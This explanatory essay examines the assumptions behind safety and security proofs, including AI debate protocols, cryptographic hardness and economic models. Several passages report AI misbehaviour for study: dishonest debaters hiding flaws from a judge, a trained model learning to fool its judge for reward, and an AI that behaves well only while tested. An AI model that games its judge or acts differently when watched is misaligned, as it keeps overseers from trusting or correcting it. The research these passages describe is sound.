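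Conditions that people have made true can become false again. In another comment under the car post, Dietterich recommended Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which documents how complex systems drift towards greater risk. He wrote that the biggest threat is often budget cuts, lay-offs and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains the system. The technician who measured the robot's braking on the worst floor in the building may leave, and a new cleaning company may use a different wax. His later talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), therefore treats safety as continual redesign.

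### Where a count is useful

Counting assumptions works for comparing versions of the same theorem stated in the same words. On some processors, the seL4 team's list of assumptions is the same as in 2009, except that the compiler is no longer on it. Nobody has merged two items or moved one into the conclusion, so the shorter list means there is one less thing to trust.

Software can help check such lists. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem relies on, including any from a library the theorem's author never read. It doesn't print the conditions in the theorem itself, so it would not flag the assumption of a perfect judge in Zarncke's debate.

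A list of assumptions that grows under criticism may be a good sign too. When the car post's claim had only two conditions, readers argued about whether it was simply false. Now that it includes a condition about pedestrians, they can ask how often people step into the road away from a crossing, and someone can find out by counting at the roadside.

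## Is a weaker assumption always better?

We can rank some assumptions by logical strength even when counting them doesn't help. "The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s²" is *logically weaker* than "the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²", because the second implies the first but not the reverse. A weaker assumption holds wherever the stronger one does, so it is at least as probable. If a theorem can still be proved from the weaker assumption, it covers every case it covered before and perhaps more. The delivery robot can stop in time even at 4 m/s², so a proof that assumes only this keeps the original guarantee and extends it to robots whose brakes have worn down to 4 m/s².

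This is a good reason to drop any premise that a proof doesn't use. But it applies only when one assumption implies the other and the conclusion stays the same.

### Where the ranking runs out

Suppose one proof assumes brakes of at least 5 m/s² and a sensor range of at least 11 m, and another assumes 4 m/s² and 13 m. A robot can satisfy either pair without satisfying the other, so neither pair is weaker. Here, a single condition lies behind both. At 10 m/s, a robot with braking $b$ and range $r$ stops in time exactly when

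$$2br > 100$$

and both pairs imply this. Usually no such formula exists. Nobody can say whether "the overseer is vigilant" is weaker than "the true world is among the agent's hypotheses". We can always join two assumptions with "or", which gives something weaker than either, but anyone who wants to use the result will normally have to establish one of the two.

Weakening an assumption too far also makes the theorem trivial. Any assumption that suffices to prove a conclusion $C$ must be at least as strong as $C$, so the weakest one is $C$ itself, and the theorem becomes "if the system is safe, it is safe". Cryptographers face the same problem with assumptions that merely restate that a scheme is secure.

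A weaker assumption can be harder to test. For example, "the brakes deliver 4 m/s² whenever there is an obstacle ahead" is weaker than "the brakes always deliver 4 m/s²". A technician can test the stronger statement on the worst floor in the building, but testing the weaker one directly would require knowing where obstacles will appear.

Weakening an assumption may also weaken the conclusion, as it did for Kosoy's learning agents and for the robot in the off-switch game once the person could make mistakes.

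### Weakest conditions that are worth having

Programmers nevertheless compute weakest assumptions on purpose. In 1975 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defined the *weakest precondition* of a program and a desired result as the condition that holds in exactly the starting states from which the program is certain to finish with that result. For simple programs, we can find it by working backwards from the result.

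Suppose that in each second the robot's program raises the speed $v$ by 1 m/s and then drives $v$ metres, which reduces the distance $d$ to the obstacle by $v$. Afterwards there should still be room to stop at 5 m/s², so we want $d > v^2/10$. Before the drive, this requires $d - v > v^2/10$. Before the increase in speed, it requires

$$d - (v+1) > \frac{(v+1)^2}{10}$$

At 9 m/s, the robot may run this step only if it has more than 20 m ahead of it.

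For this program, the condition is equivalent to the conclusion, so as far as logic is concerned it only restates it. It is useful because it is about something else. The conclusion is about what the program will do, while the condition is about two numbers that the robot can measure before it starts. (With loops, somebody usually has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, and no program can find one in every case.)

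Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Corina Păsăreanu and Howard Barringer applied the same idea to software components in 2002. Their tool determines whether a component satisfies a property in all environments, in none, or in exactly those described by an assumption that the tool generates. For a component that writes to a shared file, the assumption might be that no other component writes between its "open" and its "close". Engineers can then check each of the other components against this short rule without analysing the whole system at once.

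If a chatbot's surroundings are a person who reads its advice, the weakest assumption is that the person never reacts to the advice in a harmful way. That assumption is no easier to check than the conclusion.

### Debate with unlimited computing power

For example, researchers have spent several years replacing the assumptions in proofs about debate between AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, in which two AI debaters argue before a human judge. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's lies, so that the judge can settle questions too hard to answer unaided.

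Their theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Each such problem has a fast judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer. For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below $2^{30}$, which is about a billion, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on that half, and after 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

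The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called such results analogies. The approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said has to be tested in each setting.

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that assuming unlimited computing power hid a serious difficulty, though it looks like an idealisation that a later proof could relax. When they ran debates between people on physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

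Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. He would factor the number if he had unlimited computing power, but with ordinary computing power he can only pick a claim at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, he will find the flaw in one debate out of 1,000. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different, but they could see no such difference in the physics debates.

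### Three replacements

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the problem step by step, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other disputes one step, and a person checks only that step.

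In exchange, they assume that there is a complete argument that is short enough for an AI to write out and that people could check in full, given enough time. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

A further condition applies when human judgments vary at random. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgments required grows with $K^2$. The paper calls this number constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the printed protocol it is about 20 million even for $K = 1$. A more careful proof could surely lower it.

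The 2023 result makes a weaker assumption about the honest debater's computing power than the 2018 result, since a debater with unlimited power could also follow the 2023 strategy. But neither theorem is stronger overall, because the 2018 result covers questions whose full argument would be exponentially long and the 2023 result does not.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) then dropped the requirement to write everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses one where she thinks he is wrong and says whether his number is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge.

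Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't say which of these probabilities is badly wrong, so she earns almost nothing.

Bob can now cast a little doubt on everything, which makes an honest Alice's job harder. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the main claim. Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps would satisfy the 2023 assumption if it were written out, but it is far from stable. The new guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so this step can't be ranked either.

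The best feature of the result is that a dishonest Alice can't profit on average even if her argument is unstable. An honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose even though she is right, so a failure of the stability assumption makes the system less useful but not less safe. The exception is when designers make an argument stable by requiring many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, it would count ten studies as ten independent pieces of evidence even if they all used the same faulty data.

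The July 2026 version of the paper acknowledges an error in the original main theorem and corrects the definition of stability. The old definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given his answers to the earlier ones. The new one also requires an argument to withstand errors that occur together.

### A step that can be ranked

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the same class of stable problems. The guarantee holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The comparison is easy here because the assumption about the problem is the same.

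In the protocol, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Suppose she claims that most of 99 published papers support her view, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support her, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of catching an error by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and his chance may be as low as 2%. The *sensitivity* $\rho$ is one divided by the highest chance of catching an error that Bob can guarantee when her main claim is wrong, so it is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

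When an argument has $d$ levels, each with sensitivity at most $\rho$, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or almost a million, separate questions.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) removed the second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able and that one will be truthful. In one of their protocols, a single AI convinces the judge, provided the answer is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the human judgments change.

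Li and colleagues compared this condition with their own. For a single step, robustness implies low sensitivity, because an answer that survives a change in any 1% of the judgments has a sensitivity of at most 100. The converse fails when a decision depends entirely on one known judgment out of 1,000. Its sensitivity is 1, because Bob knows what to check, but changing that judgment changes the decision. Low sensitivity is therefore the weaker condition. The full results still can't be ranked, because Chen and colleagues require a complete description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let debaters break a question down as they go.

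### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

None of these theorems shows that trained AI systems will play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) bases a safety argument on four claims: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim.

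*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

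This is encouraging, but it depended on limiting critiques to 150 words, a rule that appears in none of the theorems. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Misleading the judge was therefore easier than correcting it in those runs. The limit fixed this, though it risks cutting off useful explanations. The debates also had only two or three turns and no chain of subclaims, so they don't test stability.

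The judge in that experiment was an AI, and people may respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference, although its questions needed little multi-step reasoning and some of its AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. The success rate fell in all four games as the AI being overseen grew stronger.

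Critics of the 2025 protocol doubt that important questions have stable arguments. One reader's example was whether the largest person alive is a man. If men and women were almost equal in size on average, a tiny change in the estimated difference could reverse the answer. The protocol also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows, which may be false if she is a much stronger model.

### Proving that an assumption is necessary

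The 2025 paper left open whether debate could work without stability. Settling that kind of question means reasoning backwards, from the conclusion to the premise. Logicians have done this systematically since the 1970s, when Harvey Friedman founded *reverse mathematics*. They start from a weak set of axioms, which roughly guarantees only the existence of objects that a program can compute, and add a theorem as an axiom. If they can then derive the stronger axiom used in the usual proof, no weaker axiom added to the same base is enough to prove the theorem.

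For example, the theorem that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum can be used to prove an axiom called weak König's lemma, which states that if a tree of yes-or-no choices has infinitely many points, some path through it goes on forever. The theorem that every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence can be used to prove a strictly stronger axiom, so any proof of it must assume more than the first theorem requires.

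Many familiar theorems are equivalent in strength to one of five systems of axioms, each stronger than the last. One exception is a version of Ramsey's theorem, which states that if we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. This version neither implies weak König's lemma nor follows from it.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for debate. If each step of the best available breakdown has sensitivity at least $\rho$, any protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments to reliably tell a true claim from a false one. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole breakdown. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they reach their answers.

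No protocol can avoid the sensitivity limit under those conditions, so researchers have to change the conditions. Chen and colleagues do this in another protocol by assuming that the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. But proving that a premise is necessary doesn't show that the premise is true. If most important questions have no stable arguments, the lower bound limits how useful debate can be.

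### Changing a premise to see what survives

When nobody can prove that a premise is necessary, researchers can still replace it and check whether the result holds. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 for models of animal and plant populations, which all simplify heavily. He suggested building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this *robustness analysis*.

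Proving a result separately under alternative assumptions is one way to weaken its premise. If $C$ follows from $A$ together with $X_1$, and also from $A$ together with $X_2$, then it follows from $A$ together with "$X_1$ or $X_2$". If the alternatives cover every possibility, $C$ follows from $A$ alone.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the alternative models seldom cover every possibility. If all the models are false, their agreement may come from a shared mistake. Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that the method helps researchers find the shared part of the models that produces the result, and they can then test that part separately.

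The debate theorems support both sides of this question. Together they show that an honest answer can win under different assumptions about the debaters' computing power, the form of the argument and what counts as winning play. But they all treat human judgment on the smallest questions as the standard of truth. The 2023 version allows judgments to vary at random, and Chen and colleagues tolerate a small share of wrong ones, but no version covers judges who are usually wrong in the same direction. If people tend to believe optimistic claims, Alice can divide a bad plan into subclaims that all sound optimistic, and the judges will approve whichever one they see.

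Weakening a premise is most informative when the new premise is easier to investigate, even if neither implies the other. The 2018 premise that debaters have unlimited computing power was false of every real debater. Its replacement, stability, is a property of particular arguments, and Bob can check it during the debate. Nobody has yet found a comparable replacement for the premise about human judgment, but researchers can measure how far it is from the truth by giving judges small questions with known answers and counting how often they err in the same direction.

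## How do cryptographers and economists judge assumptions?

Cryptographers and economists have argued for decades about theorems with doubtful premises. Cryptographers can prove very little about security without assuming that some computation is hard, and economists can't describe a market without leaving most of it out. Both fields have developed methods for judging such premises, and some of these methods also work for AI safety.

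### Turning an attack into a solution

A security proof in cryptography is usually a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attack on a scheme into a fast way to solve a problem that people believe is hard. The attack therefore can't succeed unless someone can solve that problem quickly.

In a classic 1979 example, Michael Rabin showed that anyone with a program that finds square roots modulo $N$, the product of two secret primes, can also factor $N$. Given a remainder $r$, the program finds a number whose square leaves remainder $r$ when divided by $N$. Suppose $N = 77$ and we secretly pick 10, whose square, 100, leaves remainder 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program receives only 23, so its answer doesn't depend on which of the four we picked, and half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, we calculate 45 − 10 = 35, which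 shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 10 or 67, we try again with another number.

So if factoring is hard, finding these square roots is hard too. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so it remains an assumption, but it concerns a problem that mathematicians studied long before anyone used it in cryptography.

Some reductions achieve less. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a signature scheme, which marks messages so that anyone can check who sent them. Her proof assumes that, with the new functions she uses, nobody can produce a new valid signed message even after seeing many others. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is weaker than assuming "this signature scheme is secure". If it isn't, her proof is valid but has only moved the difficulty into the assumption.

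Naor proposes grading assumptions by how easily people could show that they are false. Ideally, somebody publishes a random puzzle that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, with a solution that everyone else can check quickly. If an attack works on only one key in a million, it will almost certainly fail on a puzzle with a single key, so the puzzle has to include many.

| Grade | How people could check a break | Naor's example |
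|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | With a short puzzle, even if the attack rarely works | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | With a puzzle that gets much longer the more rarely the attack works | Undoing RSA encryption without the key is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | By running the attacker's program, since no fixed puzzle will do | A variant of RSA stays hard for an attacker who may ask for solved examples |
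| None of these | Nobody knows how | Anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent behind it |

To refute the last assumption, someone would have to present a program that produces such pairs and show that no similar program could extract the exponent. Safety proposals that depend on what an AI knows or believes face much the same difficulty.

Naor considers a proof interesting if it takes a scheme whose security is hard to falsify and bases that security on an assumption that is easy to falsify. This is close to the difference between reducing a difficulty and moving it. A falsifiable assumption may be false, but if it is, people have a reasonable chance of finding out.

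An assumption can pass Naor's test and still add little, because a designer can invent a function for one scheme and assume that nobody can reverse it. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complain that some new assumptions are "hard to untangle from the constructions which utilize them". They want assumptions that are independent of the schemes built on them. Other people then have a reason to study the assumption, and if they break it, they learn about more than one scheme.

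In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, notes for a 2013 panel discussion, Goldreich argues that theorists should never write that they can build something without also writing what they assumed. He also discusses idealised models, which replace part of a scheme with something perfect, such as a truly random function. He accepts them only as a sanity check that can rule out bad designs. Irving and colleagues took a similar view of their debate theorem when they called it an analogy. Goldreich accepts that practical cryptographers, who need something that works now, may have to settle for less.

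### Is "provable security" a contradiction?

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) look back on fifteen years of criticising security proofs. They call "provable security" an oxymoron and give examples of proofs that failed because of a fault in the description of the system, the definition of an attack, the hardness assumption or the proof itself.

One of their examples is Bluetooth. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and use these to compute a shared key. Each device also displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Lindell published a "rigorous proof of security" for this method. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found a simple attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation. The six-digit number depended only on the first coordinates, so an attacker between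 the devices could change the second coordinates to 0 without changing the number. With 25% probability, both devices then computed the key 0, which the attacker knew.

Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object and used the whole point to compute the six-digit number, so it described a safer method than the real one. The problem Bluetooth relies on was still hard, and no amount of work on the assumption that it is hard would have exposed the mistake.

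In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), Lipton, who had co-written the 1979 attack on program verification, discussed an earlier article by the same two critics. Their main target was a scheme that other researchers had broken two years after its publication. Lipton blamed the assumption that attackers would use only certain general operations. One of the scheme's designers replied in the comments that the attack worked even with only those operations, and that the proof contained an error. These two problems need different remedies, because a proof checker such as Lean can catch an error in a proof but will accept a valid proof that assumes attackers are weaker than they really are.

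The same post describes a property that every system satisfies. In 1976 Gerry Popek presented a formula meant to express that his operating system leaked no data, and he expected the proof to take two years. Lipton proved on the blackboard that the formula was true of every function, and Popek said that his team would have to find another one.

In the comments, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz accepted that Koblitz had some valid points but accused the two critics of rejecting what is useful along with what is flawed. He wrote that cryptographers know the limits of proofs and treat them as "an essential first step". Another commenter added that people had checked the field's central results as thoroughly as those of any other branch of mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the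 rest. They object most to the word "proof", which suggests certainty to outsiders, and would prefer "argument". Their concern also applies to AI safety, where many of the people who have to act on a "proof" will never read it.

### What happened in 2026

Several respected assumptions have recently been refuted or become less credible. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above 0. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

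Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding $k$ people in a network who all know one another. If ETH were true, no algorithm could do fundamentally better than trying every group of $k$. The refutation of ETH removes the premise of that argument, though Fortnow stresses that the conclusion may still be true. The theorems all began with "if ETH is true", as Goldreich recommends, so readers could tell at once which ones to stop relying on. The NP-hardness results about neural networks and learning agents depend instead on P ≠ NP, which is still open.

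Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one that appeared a month later. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs needed this social process, and here researchers applied it to a result that an AI had found and Lean had checked.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that he thought the conjectures were true. He wanted stronger reasons. P ≠ NP has further support because a fast algorithm for one hard problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, but he knew of nothing comparable for these three. All three have now been disproved, though a fourth conjecture he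 favoured turned out to be true.

One of the three concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to 0. The conjecture was that no algorithm could solve it in fundamentally fewer than $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found one that needs about $n^{1.9992}$. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the conjecture is false but nearly right for lists of that size. About 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and they all became slightly easier too. Gasarch suggests assuming instead that nobody can do better than $n^{1.5}$, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm. This weaker assumption supports weaker conclusions about the same problems.

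### Two years of review

HAWK was a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problem is to recover a tidy description of a grid from a scrambled one (*Summary of the HAWK attack*). In May 2026, HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of a selection by NIST, the US standards agency (The Hacker News, 2026).

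In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack roughly halves the number of bits of security, so that an attacker who previously needed $2^{128}$ steps, for example, would now need about $2^{64}$. Constantin (*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the selection, according to the French site Developpez (*Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*).

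HAWK's designers had done much of what Naor recommends. They had stated the hard problem precisely, which allowed van Gent and Pulles to prove that an extra symmetry of the grid would roughly halve the problem's dimension. Nobody knew of such a symmetry in HAWK until Claude found one. The designers had also published a small version, HAWK-256, for people to attack. Claude's code broke it in a few hours, which showed that the attack was real. HAWK was not yet in use.

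Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, points out that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry, even though the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. The lack of an attack during those years shows only that the reviewers did not find one with the time and tools they had. If AI makes searching much easier, assumptions that survived earlier searches need to be tested again. Green adds that doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove its main advantage, efficiency.

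Attacks can also depend on unproved assumptions. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that would recover the key much faster still, in polynomial time, if four rules of thumb about numbers hold. Such assumptions matter less in an attack than in a security proof, because people can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key.

A result from the end of November was less damaging. Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 cryptographers saw no practical threat. The attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest standard keys. The group could be this specific because the standards fix every relevant size. Johnson's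 *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that NIST continues to back the standards. Even so, Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

In all these cases the discoverers published their results, but an attacker might not. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, describes a further danger. Suppose two independent assumptions each have a 1% chance of being false, and a stranger proves that she has broken one of them without revealing which. Each now has about a 50% chance of being false, so people lose trust in both, although one may be sound. Wikström still defends security proofs, provided their assumptions are chosen with care. He also recommends schemes that stay secure as long as some of their parts do, ideally with parts that depend on very different assumptions.

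### Economists and false premises

Economists often use assumptions known to be false. Milton Friedman defended this in 1953, arguing that people should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. For example, assuming that each leaf on a tree deliberately seeks sunlight predicts roughly where the leaves will grow, even though leaves don't act deliberately. Similarly, the usual formula for falling objects assumes a vacuum, but it works well for a ball dropped from a roof, though not for a feather.

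This defence requires predictions that people can check before they rely on the theory. Engineers can check where a delivery robot stops, but nobody can confirm in advance that an AI will never cause a catastrophe, and a failure would disprove that prediction too late to help. In such cases people have to examine the assumptions.

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave replied that Friedman had mixed up three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility assumption* is the claim that something makes too little difference to matter, like air resistance for the robot. A *domain assumption*, such as "the floor is dry", limits where the theory applies. A *heuristic assumption* simplifies a first attempt, and researchers drop it later, as Mitsch and colleagues did when they let obstacles move. A false heuristic assumption does no harm if somebody later drops it, but if a domain assumption is false, the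 theorem doesn't apply.

The same sentence can state any of the three kinds of assumption, and Musgrave warned that theorists may switch between them when a theory gets into trouble. Readers therefore need to know which kind is meant. For example, Cohen and Hutter call realizability innocuous for an agent that considers every world a computer could simulate. For an agent with only two hypotheses about its brakes, realizability is a domain assumption, and it stops holding on the first freezing day.

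In 2015, Dani Rodrik called an assumption *critical* if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. Whether an assumption is critical depends on the question. Suppose people buy $q$ million packets of cigarettes when the price is $10 - q$ dollars. Competing firms supply $q$ million packets at a price of $2 + q$ dollars, while a monopolist could make any number for 2 dollars each. With competing firms or a monopolist, 4 million packets sell at 6 dollars each.

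| | Competing firms | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 million at $6 | 4 million at $6 |
| Tax of $2 per packet | 3 million at $7 | 3 million at $7 |
| Price limit of $5 | 3 million at $5 | 5 million at $5 |

An economist who wrongly assumes that a monopolist's market is competitive will still predict the effect of the tax correctly. But the same assumption leads to a wrong prediction about the price limit, which makes the monopolist sell more because holding back supply no longer raises the price. Judging a model therefore requires finding out which of its false assumptions the conclusion depends on, as well as listing them.

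Paul Pfleiderer described a common abuse of models in 2014. He calls a model a *chameleon* if its assumptions have only a doubtful connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there anyway. One of his examples is a model in which it is best for banks to borrow heavily. The model leaves out deposit insurance and the temptation to take bad risks, which are among the main reasons regulators worry about bank debt. Its conclusion passes for advice on regulation until somebody questions the assumptions, and then the model's defenders can say that it was only a theoretical exercise. Pfleiderer wants people to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before they use its conclusions.

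A corrigibility theorem could become a chameleon if a company cited it to regulators as proof that its AI accepts correction, then called it a toy model when asked how it handles errors. Nayebi instead claimed less in the newer version of his paper.

### Four questions for any premise

These debates suggest four questions about an assumption in a safety proof:

- Can anyone test it?
- Is it independent of the result?
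- Does the conclusion survive if it is slightly false?
- Have capable people tried hard to break it?

Here are answers to the first three for some of the premises behind safety and security proofs:

| Premise | Testable? | Independent of the conclusion? | Does the conclusion survive a small error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Yes, on a test track | Yes | Yes, down to about 3.3 m/s² if there is no delay |
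| Factoring is hard | Yes, with public puzzles | Yes | Usually, with longer keys |
| The true world is among the agent's hypotheses | Only in part, when data contradict all of them | Yes | Not in general |
| The overseer is vigilant | In part, with planted bad proposals | Yes | Not as Nayebi defines vigilance |
| The assistant does almost exactly what its true utilities reward | Only where somebody knows the true scores | Hardly | Yes, in proportion to the error |

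The last row shows why one good answer isn't enough. Nayebi's bound tolerates small errors, but its premise nearly restates its conclusion. ETH was false even though it was independent of the results that relied on it.

The answer to the fourth question depends on who tried, with what tools, and whether they would have published a success. AI safety has two good attempts at this kind of test: the hidden counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted for network verifiers, and ARIA's planned contests between teams that build verified software and a team that attacks it. Both deal with software, where people can usually agree on what counts as a break.

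### Where the comparison fails

Premises about the physical world or human values rarely have a public puzzle like Naor's. For some cryptographic problems, such as the discrete logarithm, any case can be converted into a random one, so a method that solves random cases can solve every case. A single published puzzle can therefore represent all of them. No similar conversion lets a test in one building represent all buildings. A camera that detects every obstacle in a test warehouse may still miss a glass door in an office, and a prize for fooling it in the warehouse would not reveal this.

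A puzzle also needs a solution that everyone accepts. Anyone can multiply two primes and check whether they give the published number. A photograph of a glass door that the network missed is nearly as clear, so people can at least refute some claims about perception. But if somebody presents a plan as proof that a specification of harm is wrong, people may disagree about whether the plan is harmful, and no calculation will settle it.

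The difficulty of factoring also doesn't depend on who is watching, whereas an AI system that can recognise a test might behave well in every public challenge and differently afterwards. Researchers can test an overseer's vigilance by hiding bad plans among good ones, but only using plans they already know are bad.
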